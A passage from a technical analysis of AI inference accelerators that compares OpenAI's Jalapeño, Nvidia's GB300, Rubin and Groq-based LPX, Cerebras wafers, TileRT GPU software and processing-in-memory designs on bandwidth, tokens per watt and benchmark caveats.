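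Keeping only part of the data on the chip can still make models faster. *TPU v4* describes a test in which Google switched off an extra on-chip memory. With the memory on, Google's production models ran 1.2 times as fast overall, and a recurrent network with small weights and small batches ran twice as fast.

TPU 8i also has 4-bit arithmetic, which Ironwood lacks. Ibarra and colleagues expect it to compete with Vera Rubin, but they had not yet tested it when they wrote.

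### How Jalapeño works

OpenAI developed Jalapeño with Broadcom and announced it in June 2026 as a "blank-slate design" for language-model inference. The chip has one large compute die and six stacks of HBM4. Its matrix engine is a systolic array like a TPU's, but it can also work efficiently on smaller matrices.

The table compares Jalapeño with Nvidia's last two generations. Jalapeño's specifications come from ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), and GB300's 4-bit rate from Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Rubin's power rating comes from Rißka's *OpenAI Jalapeño* (2026), and its 4-bit rate from Shan, Xie and Nanos's *OpenAI Jalapeño* (2026).

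| | Jalapeño | GB300, per GPU | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power rating | 700 W | 1,400 W | 1,800 to 2,300 W |
| Memory bandwidth | 15.4 TB/s | 8 TB/s | about 22 TB/s |
| 4-bit operations per second | 13.4 quadrillion | 15 quadrillion | 35 quadrillion |
| Bandwidth per watt | 22 GB/s | 5.7 GB/s | 10 to 12 GB/s |
| 4-bit operations per second per watt | 19 trillion | 11 trillion | 15 to 19 trillion |
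| Operations per byte at the roofline's corner | 870 | 1,880 | about 1,600 |

Jalapeño has nearly four times GB300's bandwidth per watt and 1.8 times its arithmetic per watt. OpenAI gave memory a larger share of the power than Nvidia did. Ma and Patterson's figure for HBM4's energy per byte implies that the six stacks alone would draw about 375 of the 700 watts at full speed. At 8 bits, the chip performs only 3.4 quadrillion operations a second, a quarter of its peak rate at 4 bits.

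The most unusual part of the design is the path between memory and the arithmetic units. On a GPU, any core can read any part of the HBM through a shared memory system. This makes programming easier, but the data travels a long way and requests interfere with one another. On Nvidia's A100, moving data across the chip took nearly twice as much energy as reading the DRAM.

OpenAI divided Jalapeño into 64 slices. Each slice has its own cores and about 3.4 GB of the HBM, which it reads at 240 GB a second. The software places weights and KV cache in the slice that will use them, so most reads travel only a short distance. When slices combine their results, they use a separate network for common patterns of exchange, and all other traffic goes through a general network.

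This saves energy and time only if the software places the data well. Jalapeño's cores also have hardware caches, whereas most AI accelerators have on-chip memory that the program manages. The chip therefore has to fetch data before a core needs it, and a late fetch leaves the core waiting. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* describes this as a drawback of the design. OpenAI uses its coding agent, Codex, to search for the best fetching pattern for each matrix size.

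Jalapeño runs prefill and decode on the same chips. According to ServeTheHome, OpenAI argues that the balance between the two changes with demand, so a fleet with separate groups of chips for each phase always has some that are idle but still drawing power. Jalapeño can switch off the parts that a phase does not need, and the KV cache stays where it is. Shan and colleagues accept this argument for changeable traffic, but they think separate groups can still be better where demand is large, stable and predictable.

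Even so, bandwidth alone does not determine Jalapeño's speed. The 128 chips in a rack can together read nearly two petabytes a second, enough to read a trillion-weight model stored at 4 bits per weight almost 4,000 times. The fastest speed OpenAI measured with a model of that size was 694 tokens a second per user, and the company acknowledges that the system falls well short of its bandwidth limit.

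### How large Jalapeño's lead is

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares Jalapeño with Nvidia's chips on three open-weight models from InferenceX, again with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. None of the systems used speculative decoding. The efficiency figures are total input and output tokens divided by the chips' rated power.

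| Model and rival | Peak tokens per second per kilowatt (Jalapeño / rival) | Lead | Rival's top speed per user | Tokens per second per kilowatt at that speed (Jalapeño / rival) | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, GB200 | 85,448 / 44,960 | 1.9× | 535 tokens/s | 22,935 / 427 | 54× |
| DeepSeek R1, GB300 | 19,641 / 11,781 | 1.7× | 169 tokens/s | 12,258 / 118 | 104× |
| Kimi K2.5, GB300 | 18,195 / 11,862 | 1.5× | 182 tokens/s | 6,744 / 120 | 56× |

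Jalapeño's leads of 54 to 104 times were measured near GB300's maximum speed per user. To give one user 169 tokens a second, GB300 has to shrink its batch until each GPU produces only 165 tokens a second, input included. That is roughly what eight GPUs would produce if they served a single user between them. Jalapeño can give a user up to 700 tokens a second, so at 169 it can still run a large batch. The ratio therefore compares a chip running a large batch with one running a very small batch. At a slightly higher speed, GB300 could not run the test and the ratio would be infinite.

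GB300's limit of 169 tokens a second also depends on the rules of the test. In the July comparison with Vera Rubin, GB300 could barely reach 300 tokens a second on the same model. The large ratios still show that operators can offer very fast responses with reasonable energy use on Jalapeño but not on GB300, though the ratios do not apply at ordinary chat speeds.

The peak leads are a better guide for a full data centre, but they depend less on memory than the chip's design might suggest. Eight of every nine tokens in this test belong to the prompt, and processing the prompt (prefill) is usually compute-bound. Jalapeño's 1.5 to 1.7 times lead over GB300 is close to its 1.8 times advantage in arithmetic per watt and far below its advantage in bandwidth.

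GB300 is faster per chip. Multiplying the DeepSeek R1 results by the power ratings gives about 13,700 tokens a second for Jalapeño and 16,500 for GB300, so Jalapeño's per-kilowatt lead comes entirely from its lower power. On Kimi K2.5, GB300 produces 30% more tokens per chip. A per-kilowatt measure is the right one for an operator who can get more chips but not more electricity, although TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* calls the choice cherry-picking.

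The lead also depends on which power figure goes into the calculation. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* gives all-in utility power as 1.18 kilowatts for each Jalapeño and 2.55 for each GB300, and reports that the gap is narrower on this basis. For peak throughput on DeepSeek R1, those figures make it wider:

| Power figure | Jalapeño, tokens per second per kilowatt | GB300, tokens per second per kilowatt | Lead |
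|---|---|---|---|
| Chip rating: 0.70 and 1.40 kW | 19,641 | 11,781 | 1.7× |
| All-in utility power: 1.18 and 2.55 kW | about 11,700 | about 6,500 | 1.8× |

GB300 has twice Jalapeño's rated power but 2.16 times its utility power, so comparing the chips on utility power favours Jalapeño. However, the figure of 1.18 kilowatts for Jalapeño's utility power may be too low. Shan and colleagues put the power of two racks, with 128 Jalapeño chips in total, at about 160 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip before cooling. That would bring Jalapeño's lead back to 1.7 times, and adding cooling would reduce it further.

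OpenAI also measured Jalapeño's sustained power at 550 watts or less, well below the chip's rating. Comparing that measurement with GB300's full 1,400-watt rating would be unfair, because GB300 may also have drawn less than its rating.

Many operators use multi-token prediction. When GB300 runs with it, Jalapeño's peak lead on DeepSeek R1 falls to about 1.5 times, and its advantage in end-to-end latency falls from 3.6 to 2.2 times. Jalapeño ran without it in both comparisons.

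### Objections to the results

OpenAI produced all the numbers. Shan and colleagues watched InferenceX runs in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that Jalapeño scored as well as Nvidia's chips on a set of maths problems, but they did not run the full suite themselves. The Jalapeño chips were engineering samples, so nobody has yet shown how the system behaves across thousands of chips in a working data centre.

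The single-turn test is also easy, because it leaves out the long sessions of coding agents. Nvidia and AMD have published results for AgentX, a test that covers such sessions, on larger and newer models than the three OpenAI chose. Jalapeño had no AgentX results when OpenAI published its figures. The chip has less memory than GB300 but about 50% more memory per watt, so it may do well in long sessions, although its caching software is untested in them.

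Because the hardware and software are at an early stage, the results could equally understate what Jalapeño can do. Shan and colleagues report that the next revision of the chip should have about 25% better performance per watt. At some speeds, software changes more than doubled throughput in less than two weeks. OpenAI had not designed the chip around any of the three models and had no code for DeepSeek's compressed attention until it prepared for this test.

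The most serious objection is that the comparison uses Blackwell rather than Rubin. Jalapeño uses HBM4 and Blackwell uses the older HBM3E, so part of Jalapeño's lead comes from newer memory. Rubin also uses HBM4 and has begun to reach customers. OpenAI expects only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), and most of the early production will come in late 2027.

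### Jalapeño against Rubin

Shan and colleagues compared OpenAI's results for Jalapeño with the measurements of Vera Rubin that CoreWeave published in July. They found that Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt, even though Vera Rubin used multi-token prediction and Jalapeño did not. The two produced nearly the same number of tokens per dollar.

A rough calculation from published figures suggests that Jalapeño and Vera Rubin used about the same energy per token on DeepSeek R1. At 169 tokens a second per user, Jalapeño's 12,258 tokens per second per kilowatt amount to about 950 output tokens a second per chip. That is 1.24 joules per output token at 1.18 kilowatts of utility power, or 1.31 at 1.25 kilowatts. Vera Rubin used about 1.25 joules per token at 150 tokens a second per user, if its reported 800,000 tokens a second were for one megawatt. Jalapeño served each user slightly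 faster and did not use speculative decoding.

Shan and colleagues say speculative decoding cuts the cost of a token by a factor of three to five, and they expect Jalapeño to benefit once OpenAI adds it. The gain may be smaller when the chip is fully loaded, because speculative decoding uses spare arithmetic capacity and Jalapeño has only about half as much of that capacity per byte of bandwidth as Nvidia's GPUs. A large gain is more plausible at high speeds and small batches, where most of the arithmetic units are idle.

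Rubin will improve too, since CoreWeave's results came from a pre-production rack. According to the specifications, Jalapeño has about twice Rubin's bandwidth per watt, which should make it more efficient in memory-bound decode. At Rubin's lower power setting, the two chips have the same 4-bit arithmetic throughput per watt, so their efficiency should be similar for prefill and full batches. No one has yet tested both chips on the same work.

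### Trainium, MTIA and Maia

Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have also designed accelerators, but there is much less evidence of how efficiently these run language models. Shan and colleagues ranked Jalapeño against every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test, but not against Amazon's Trainium, Meta's MTIA or Microsoft's Maia.

Trainium is the most widely used of the three. Peake reports that Anthropic runs its Claude models on more than a million Trainium chips. This shows that a large customer finds the chips worthwhile, but the reason could be price or availability rather than efficiency.

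According to Epoch AI's figures, MTIA's peak 16-bit arithmetic per watt was 1.5 times the H100's in 2024, but that is a poor guide to efficiency during decode. Shan and colleagues describe Meta's and Microsoft's programmes as having made little progress, despite starting much earlier than OpenAI's. A buyer offered any of these chips would need to run its own models on them and measure the whole system's power use.

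## Keeping the model in on-chip memory, alone or paired with GPUs

Jalapeño and Google's TPUs read a model's weights from HBM. Groq and Cerebras, two American chip designers, omit HBM and keep the weights in SRAM on the processor. Their chips can generate text for a single user several times as fast as a GPU. But SRAM holds so little that a large model needs a dozen wafer-sized chips or a thousand ordinary ones. Running them all often takes more energy per token than a GPU uses with a full batch.

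### Decode without HBM

Nvidia licensed the technology behind Groq's chip, the language processing unit (LPU), in December 2025 and announced in August 2026 that racks of the current version were in full production. The Groq 3 LPU has 500 MB of SRAM, according to Nvidia, and reads it at 150 terabytes a second. A Rubin GPU has 576 times as much memory but reads it at 22 terabytes a second. The LPU can therefore read its whole memory in 3.3 microseconds, while the GPU needs 13 milliseconds.

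Before serving begins, software divides the model among many LPUs, and each chip keeps its share of the weights. Only small vectors of intermediate results then travel between chips. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* (2026) compares this to an assembly line, with one group of chips computing the first layers and passing the result to the next.

An assembly line lets the chips serve several users at once, each at a different stage, but it doesn't speed up any one token. For that, the software has to split each layer among many chips, a method called tensor parallelism. The chips must then combine their results in every layer before they can start the next. Peddie, in *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference*, gives the time for one transfer as

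$$\text{transfer time} = A + \frac{N}{B}$$

Here *A* is the fixed delay before the first bit arrives, *N* is the amount of data and *B* is the bandwidth of the link. In decode for one user, *N* is tiny. An LPU link running at 112 gigabits a second takes 23 nanoseconds to send 320 bytes, but the delay between chips is 350 nanoseconds, according to Tom's Hardware. Doubling the bandwidth would shorten the transfer by only 3%, so Groq's engineers concentrated on reducing the delay.

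### Groq's fixed schedule

While a program runs, a GPU's hardware selects the next task, checks caches for data and resolves conflicts when two requests need the same path. Each of these steps takes a variable amount of time. Groq removed this hardware and left the decisions to the compiler, the software that translates the model into instructions.

The chip consists of vertical strips, each with one job: storing data, multiplying matrices, rearranging vectors or doing simpler arithmetic. Vectors of 320 elements move sideways across the strips, exactly one step per clock cycle. The compiler can therefore calculate where every vector will be at any moment, and it times each instruction to reach its strip just as the data arrives. The chip has no caches, so reads never take longer than planned.

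The same schedule covers the links. Each LPU has 96 of them and also routes its neighbours' data. Groq's compiler assigns every link for every clock cycle in advance, so a chip sends a vector as soon as it is ready and the receiving chip uses it on arrival. The data doesn't carry an address. On an ordinary network, the sender has to request a link and wait for the receiver to confirm, and the data may have to queue. *Nvidia* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026) describes an expected production layout in which data crosses at most two links between any two chips in a rack.

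The compiler also overlaps sending with computing. NVIDIA explains that an LPU computes 320 columns of a matrix multiplication's result, then sends them while it computes the next 320. This way, the chip's links don't sit idle until the whole multiplication finishes.

Because the schedule is fixed, the compiler can predict when the chip will need more current, and the system can request it from the voltage regulators in advance. Nvidia's engineers said this reduced voltage dips by 60%, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026).

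LPUs are less flexible because every step is fixed in advance. This makes it harder to handle the unpredictable prompt lengths of real traffic and mixture-of-experts models, which choose their experts as they run. GPUs also aren't synchronised with the LPUs' clock, so Nvidia had to connect the two through a programmable chip.

### Cerebras's wafer

Chip factories print many copies of a chip on a round silicon wafer and cut them apart. Cerebras keeps most of the wafer whole, as one square processor of 46,225 square millimetres. The current version, the WSE-3 Turbo, has 900,000 small cores and 44 GB of SRAM. ServeTheHome reports that it can read this memory at 43 petabytes a second. Groq needs 88 LPUs to match the 44 GB capacity.

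Every wafer has flaws, and a flaw that would ruin one ordinary chip would ruin Cerebras's entire wafer-sized chip, so the company includes spare cores. jiahanxie353's *Cerebras Systems and the Wafer-Scale Engine* describes how engineers disable the faulty cores and reroute the connections around them to restore a regular grid. Delivering power is harder, because a wafer draws tens of kilowatts and the voltage would drop too far if the current came in only from the edges. The current therefore enters from behind, across the whole surface. The silicon, circuit board and cooling plate also expand by different amounts as they warm up.

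Most exchanges between cores stay on the wafer, where the links are short. Between wafers, bandwidth falls to 300 GB a second and a message takes at least two microseconds. That is much slower than Groq's links, but a token crosses between wafers far less often than between Groq chips. If each wafer holds a run of consecutive layers, spreading a model over 12 wafers adds about 24 microseconds of delay per token, which would still allow tens of thousands of tokens a second.

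In August 2026 Cerebras announced the CS-4, a rack with three of these wafers. Gear Live reports that the processor is the existing WSE-3 with its clock raised from about 1.4 to 2.8 gigahertz.

### How many chips a large model needs

A model with a trillion weights takes up 500 GB at 4 bits per weight. The table shows how many chips it takes just to hold them.

| Processor | Memory | Number needed | Total power of the processors |
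|---|---|---|---|
| Groq 3 LPU | 0.5 GB | 1,000 | about 600 kW |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | 12 | about 320 kW |
| Cerebras WSE-3 Turbo | 44 GB | 12 | up to about 650 kW |
| Rubin GPU | 288 GB | 2 | 3.6 to 4.6 kW |

The power figures for the SRAM chips are uncertain. Nvidia gave none when it introduced the LPU. The 600 watts per chip used here comes from an unnamed analyst quoted in More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* (2026), which could not confirm it. ServeTheHome puts the WSE-3 at about 27 kilowatts but gives no figure for the Turbo. The table assumes the Turbo draws at most twice as much, because Cerebras doubled the power supply and cooling for each wafer.

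The LPU count may also be too low, because the current chip calculates at 8 bits and Nvidia plans to add its 4-bit format only in the next version, the LP35. If the weights had to be stored at 8 bits, the model would need 2,000 LPUs.

Nvidia sells LPUs in racks of 256, called LPX, so the model fills four racks and leaves 12 GB free for the KV cache. GPU operators lower the energy per token by serving hundreds of users together, but these racks have almost no room for that many users' caches. Vera Rubin used about 1.25 joules per output token on DeepSeek R1 at 150 tokens a second per user. To match that energy per token, the four LPX racks would have to produce about 490,000 tokens a second. Even if every user received 1,000 tokens a second, the racks would be serving about 490 users, with 24 MB of cache each. With DeepSeek V3's compact cache, 24 MB holds roughly 700 tokens, or a page of text.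 Another LPX rack used only for cache would draw 154 kilowatts and hold about 30 contexts of 128,000 tokens.

Each LPX rack also has 12 terabytes of ordinary DDR5 memory. It could store many more conversations, but the chips would have to read them at DDR5's speed, losing the advantage of SRAM.

### Why SRAM has almost stopped shrinking

For decades, each new manufacturing process let designers fit about twice as much SRAM into the same area. Cerebras's wafers show how this changed, because all three generations have the same area. AnandTech's *Cerebras Unveils Wafer Scale Engine Two (WSE2)* gives the figures for the first two.

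| Wafer | Process | Transistors | SRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSE-1 | 16 nm | 1.2 trillion | 18 GB |
| WSE-2 | 7 nm | 2.6 trillion | 40 GB |
| WSE-3 | 5 nm | 4.0 trillion | 44 GB |

Between the first two generations of Cerebras's chip, the transistor count and SRAM capacity both grew 2.2-fold. In the next generation, the transistor count grew by 54% and SRAM by only 10%, partly because Cerebras chose to use most of the new transistors for arithmetic and control. At six transistors per bit, SRAM accounts for about three-quarters of the transistors in the WSE-2 but only half of those in the WSE-3. Groq's SRAM has also grown slowly, from 230 MB per chip on a 14-nanometre process to 500 MB on Samsung's 4-nanometre one.

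The cause lies in the memory cell, which has six transistors. Four hold the bit, and the other two connect it to the wires for reading and writing. The cell works only if the strengths of these transistors stay in the right proportion. Manufactured transistors always vary slightly, and the variation matters more as transistors get smaller. If it is too large, the cell may lose its bit during a read or fail to accept a new one. An LPU has four billion cells, so even a very rare fault would affect some of them. Designers of ordinary logic can also save area with simpler transistors and denser layouts, but SRAM cells already use nearly the smallest arrangement that works.

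Newer processes cost more per square millimetre, so if the SRAM cell stays the same size, a gigabyte of SRAM becomes more expensive with each new process, while the models that have to fit in it keep growing. An SRAM chip therefore gains less from the newest factories than a GPU does. Patel and colleagues see an advantage in this for Nvidia, because the LPU uses Samsung's older process and no HBM, and so takes none of Nvidia's scarce supply of HBM or TSMC 3-nanometre capacity. Both Nvidia and Cerebras plan to get around SRAM's limited capacity by stacking DRAM on later chips.

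### Measured speed

Artificial Analysis ran the first outside test of LPX in August 2026, on a system in Nvidia's own data centre. It used Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google with 31 billion weights. The median speed was 3,431 output tokens a second with 100,000 tokens of context and 3,382 with 10,000, so the longer context did not slow the system down. Tom's Hardware reports that the next-fastest public service reached 870 tokens a second.

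That fourfold lead somewhat overstates Nvidia's advantage. Its system was private and handled 50 requests one after another, while the other services were shared with paying customers. The model also suited the hardware. At 8 bits, its weights fit on 62 LPUs, and every weight is used for every token, so the compiler doesn't have to handle a choice of experts. No comparable test exists for a model with a trillion weights, the size for which Nvidia mainly advertises LPX.

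Nvidia reports higher speeds from its own tests, with a median of 4,767 tokens a second on coding questions and 10,996 in a demonstration on stage.

At 3,431 tokens a second, each token takes 291 microseconds. If all 256 chips in a rack read at once, they could read the rack's entire SRAM in a little over 3 microseconds, so memory bandwidth no longer limits the system's speed. Nearly all the time must go to chips waiting for their turn or for one another's results, much as *LIMINAL* predicted for designs with very fast memory. Even faster SRAM would barely help. To generate tokens faster, Nvidia would have to shorten the delays further or get more tokens out of each pass.

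### Speed and energy per token

Reading a bit from SRAM takes much less energy than reading it from HBM. At the A100's energy per bit, reading Gemma's 31 GB of weights takes 3.2 joules from HBM and 0.4 joules from SRAM. For a single user, that saves almost 3 joules per token, but a faster SRAM chip is not necessarily more efficient overall.

The chips' total energy use is much larger than this saving. At 600 watts per chip, a full LPX rack serving one user at the measured speed would use 45 joules per token, or 11 joules if the test needed only the 62 chips that hold the weights. Serving several users at once would reduce the energy per token, since a single request leaves most of the chips idle, but neither Artificial Analysis nor Nvidia has published the rack's total output or power for this test. A GPU with a full batch also uses each reading of the weights for all its users, which removes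 most of the 3 joules that SRAM was supposed to save.

Nvidia nevertheless claims that Vera Rubin and LPX together deliver up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt on models with a trillion weights, a figure it labels a projection. Counterpoint Research's *GTC 2026 NVIDIA’s LPU Strategy and the Rise of Agentic AI Infrastructure* gives the baseline as a Blackwell NVL72 rack on its own.

CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* (2026) gives the speed as 500 tokens a second per user. Blackwell can barely reach 300 on DeepSeek R1, which is smaller, so the baseline is close to zero and the ratio is correspondingly large. (CRN also gives the output as 300 tokens a second per megawatt. That would not be enough for even one user at this speed, so the real figure was probably 300,000.)

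The 35 times figure also includes Rubin's own improvement. In July, Nvidia claimed that Vera Rubin without any LPUs produces about ten times as many tokens per megawatt as Grace Blackwell (Hsiao, 2026, *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*). The two multiples are for different speeds, so dividing one by the other would not isolate what LPX adds.

Power gives a rough test of when LPX is worth adding. Nvidia rates a Vera Rubin rack at 227 kilowatts, and four LPX racks would add about 614 kilowatts, so the combination would have to produce 3.7 times as many tokens as the Vera Rubin rack alone to match its output per megawatt. That is plausible at speeds where Rubin has to run very small batches, but very unlikely at ordinary chat speeds. Nvidia's own curves show the same pattern. ServeTheHome reports that LPUs raised the fastest speed per user up to fivefold, but that total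 output per watt fell as they took over more of the work.

Cerebras makes an even bolder claim for the CS-4, that it runs twice as fast as the CS-3 and produces ten times the tokens per watt. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives no model or speed per user for the tenfold figure. The gain cannot come from the processor alone, since a chip that runs twice as fast on roughly twice the power does about the same work per joule. The new links between wafers may allow larger batches, or Cerebras may have compared the systems at a speed that the CS-3 could barely reach. Buyers have no basis for planning on a tenfold saving until someone measures a CS-4's power draw at the wall.

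### Why the SRAM chips now work beside GPUs

Patel and colleagues consider the LPU very fast but uneconomical as a standalone system for serving many users. Nvidia addresses this by giving it only the work that suits it, which extends an idea that operators already use with GPUs alone.

In ordinary serving, prefill and decode share the same chips, so a long prompt delays everyone who is waiting for the next token. If the operator gives decode priority, new users wait longer for their answers to begin. Disaggregated serving avoids this, but the prefill chips then have to send the KV cache over the network to the decode chips. For Llama 3 70B with an 8-bit cache, a 4,096-token prompt produces 0.67 GB, which takes about 7 milliseconds to send at 800 gigabits a second. The cache for a 131,072-token prompt takes about a fifth of a second.

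Patel, Nishball and Chen (2025), in *Another Giant Leap*, note that the method works very well only for long answers and certain ratios of input to output. The operator also has to guess how many chips each phase will need. If both phases run on identical GPUs, software can easily correct a wrong guess by moving GPUs from one phase to the other. An LPU cannot take over much prefill, so the operator is left with the ratio of GPUs to LPUs it bought.

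NVIDIA describes three ways to divide the work between Vera Rubin and LPX:

| Arrangement | Rubin GPUs | LPUs | What crosses the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prefill and decode | Prefill | All of decode | The KV cache, once per turn |
| Split layers | Prefill, attention and the KV cache | Feed-forward networks | Intermediate results, in each full-attention layer |
| Drafting | The main model | A small model that guesses tokens | The guessed tokens and corrections |

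The first option is the simplest, but the LPUs have to hold the cache as well as the weights, so it suits a small model like Gemma serving few users.

Splitting each layer between GPUs and LPUs solves the cache problem by keeping the KV cache in the GPUs' HBM. In each layer, a GPU reads the user's cache and computes attention, then sends the result to the LPUs that hold that layer's feed-forward network. The LPUs apply their weights and send their output back to the GPU for the next layer. StorageReview calculates that feed-forward networks make up 95% to 99% of the size of seven large open models. These networks don't grow with the conversation, so an operator can work out in advance how many LPUs a model needs, and only the GPUs need more memory for longer conversations.

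Without the experts' weights, the GPUs also have more HBM for caches and can serve more users. Each expert then receives more tokens, which improves efficiency in a mixture-of-experts model.

This still takes many LPUs. DeepSeek R1's feed-forward networks have 669 billion weights, which at 8 bits need more than five LPX racks. The exchanges must also be very fast. DeepSeek R1 has 61 layers, so each token crosses between the GPUs and LPUs 122 times. At 1,000 tokens a second without speculative decoding, each crossing can take only 8 microseconds, including the computing at both ends. The system hides some of the delay by alternating between two or more small batches, so that the GPUs handle one while the LPUs handle another. This keeps the chips busy but doesn't shorten any single user's wait.

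Drafting, which splits speculative decoding between the two kinds of chip, puts the least load on the network. Patel and colleagues expect speculative decoding to add about 1.5 to 2 tokens per step. Faster drafting shortens the step but doesn't increase the number of tokens added.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Groq chips could make up as much as 25% of an installation, so even Nvidia, which sells them, presents them as an addition to GPUs. Cerebras also plans to pair its systems with AMD's GPU racks and Amazon's Trainium chips, according to Futurum's *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip* (2026).

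### What became of Rubin CPX

If a separate chip makes sense for decode, one might make sense for prefill too. A GPU that does only prefill wastes most of its expensive HBM. In September 2025 Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a prefill GPU that uses cheaper GDDR7 memory.

| | Rubin CPX, as announced | Rubin, as specified at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations per second | 20 quadrillion | 33 quadrillion |
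| Memory | 128 GB of GDDR7 | 288 GB of HBM4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2 TB/s | 20.5 TB/s |
| Operations per byte at the roofline's corner | 10,000 | about 1,600 |

Rubin CPX had 60% of Rubin's arithmetic speed and a tenth of its memory bandwidth. Patel and colleagues estimated its power rating at about 800 watts and its memory cost at a fifth of Rubin's. They called it a "game changer" and expected Nvidia's competitors would have to rework their plans.

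Nvidia promised the chip for the end of 2026, but by March 2026 LPX had replaced it on the company's roadmap. A spokesperson told CRN that Nvidia was concentrating on decode. Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's data-centre computing business, said the idea might return with the Feynman generation, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap*.

Reports since then conflict. In September, 李's *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目* relayed a finding by the supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo that Nvidia had restarted the project and planned production for early 2027. The new version would have 168 GB of HBM4, nearly the arithmetic speed of a standard Rubin and a power rating of up to 2,300 watts. But on 17 November, HardverFokusz's *NVIDIA Rubin HPC GPU* (2026) reported that Nvidia had confirmed at a supercomputing conference that Rubin CPX was cancelled.

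HardverFokusz is a small Hungarian site and Kuo is a single analyst, so neither report is conclusive. Both could be right if Nvidia meant only the GDDR7 design it announced in 2025. That design will almost certainly not ship. The redesign would lose much of the original reason for building the chip, because it uses the same costly memory as an ordinary Rubin and just as much power. A buyer should plan to run prefill on standard GPUs.

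### TileRT, fast decode on ordinary GPUs

SRAM chips also face competition from better GPU software. Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026), in *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?*, calculate that a server with eight B200 GPUs has enough bandwidth to give one user about 3,000 tokens a second from GLM-5, a Chinese model with 744 billion weights, at 4-bit precision. Real systems are far slower, because at these speeds a GPU spends much of its time starting and stopping kernels and waiting for memory to respond.

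CUDA Graphs, which Chen tested on the H100, launches kernels faster but leaves them separate. When each kernel ends, the GPU still has to write the results to memory and clear its on-chip storage. TileRT combines the entire decode phase into one kernel that starts once and keeps running. Intermediate results can stay on the chip, and different parts of each GPU fetch data, calculate and communicate at the same time. Whole GPUs also specialise. In the attention layers of GLM-5.1, one GPU picks out which earlier tokens matter and the other seven compute attention over them. Much of this imitates Groq's approach of fixing the schedule in advance and overlapping computation with communication.

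In August 2026 Shan and colleagues published a test on eight B200s. The figures are tokens per second for one user:

| Tokens in / out | TileRT, 8-bit | Best other result, 8-bit | Best other result, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 / 1,000 | 340 | 114 | 181 |
| 1,000 / 1,000 | 494 | 136 | 256 |

TileRT was about three times as fast as the best conventional software at the same precision, and nearly twice as fast as the best 4-bit result. LPX was still roughly seven to ten times as fast as TileRT in Artificial Analysis' test. The two systems ran different models, but the models differ less than their total sizes suggest, since GLM-5 reads about 42 GB of weights per token at 8 bits and Gemma 31 GB.

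The comparison looks better for the GPUs on energy. If a Blackwell GPU draws 1,200 watts, as OpenAI assumes, TileRT used about 19 to 28 joules per token for decode, within the rough range of 11 to 45 for LPX with a single user. Both use a lot of energy per token. A conventional GB300 system with 12 simultaneous requests produced 50% more tokens per GPU than TileRT, counting both input and output tokens, and still gave each user 154 tokens a second.

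TileRT can serve only one request at a time on each server. It supports very few models, because engineers must plan the single kernel separately for each, and a new kind of attention can invalidate much of that work. Shan and colleagues had not yet tested it on long coding sessions. However, Xiaomi and the Chinese developer Z.ai already use it in commercial services to run fast versions of their models.

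Software can approach the speed limit set by HBM bandwidth but cannot raise it. Eight B200s running GLM-5 at 8 bits could generate at most about 1,500 tokens a second for one user without speculative decoding, and TileRT has reached a third of that. Eight Rubin GPUs would have 2.75 times the bandwidth, so the same software might reach 1,000 tokens a second or a little more on them, if fixed delays don't cancel too much of the gain. A service that needs several thousand tokens a second per user will still need SRAM.

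For a service that needs a few hundred tokens per second, GPUs have the advantage of being useful for other work. An operator can assign a few servers to fast decode in the afternoon and return them to ordinary batches at night, whereas LPUs and wafer-scale chips justify their cost only while enough customers are paying for speed. Nobody yet knows how large that demand will be, so it makes sense to offer a fast tier on existing GPUs first, and to buy SRAM chips once customers regularly pay for speeds the GPUs cannot reach.

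## Computing inside or next to the memory

Groq and Cerebras avoid HBM by keeping weights in SRAM, which holds too little for a large model. Other designers keep a denser memory and do the arithmetic inside or next to it, because moving the data uses much of the energy of a memory read. One theoretical design is projected to cut energy use 50-fold. But the largest savings come from simulations and makers' specifications, and most shrink when compared against a GPU serving a full batch.

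### Four remedies

Ma and Patterson propose four ways to make hardware better suited to decode. High-bandwidth flash would stack flash chips as HBM stacks DRAM, giving about ten times the capacity of HBM. Processing near memory would put arithmetic on a separate die close to the DRAM. Three-dimensional stacking, a form of the same idea, would put the logic directly above or below the memory. Low-latency links would shorten the time chips wait for one another.

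Improving the links between chips requires no new kind of memory. Designers can choose a network with fewer hops, as Google did for TPU 8i, or have the switches add up partial results on the way. A chip can also write small incoming messages straight into SRAM instead of DRAM. Ma and Patterson suggest that a system could substitute an earlier result for a message that arrives too late, if the answers stay good enough.

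Many papers use "processing in memory" for anything that brings arithmetic and memory together. Ma and Patterson reserve the term for arithmetic on the memory die itself, and use "processing near memory" when the two are on separate dies. The distinction matters because a shared die forces both parts to use the same manufacturing process and the same small budget for heat. Their comparison for data centres includes these points:

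| | Processing in memory | Processing near memory |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth per watt, against ordinary memory | 5 to 10 times | 2 to 5 times |
| Size of the pieces the model must fit into | 32 to 64 MB | 16 to 32 GB |
| Manufacturing process for the logic | DRAM process: slower, more power | Logic process |
| Memory density | Lower, because logic takes up space | Unchanged |

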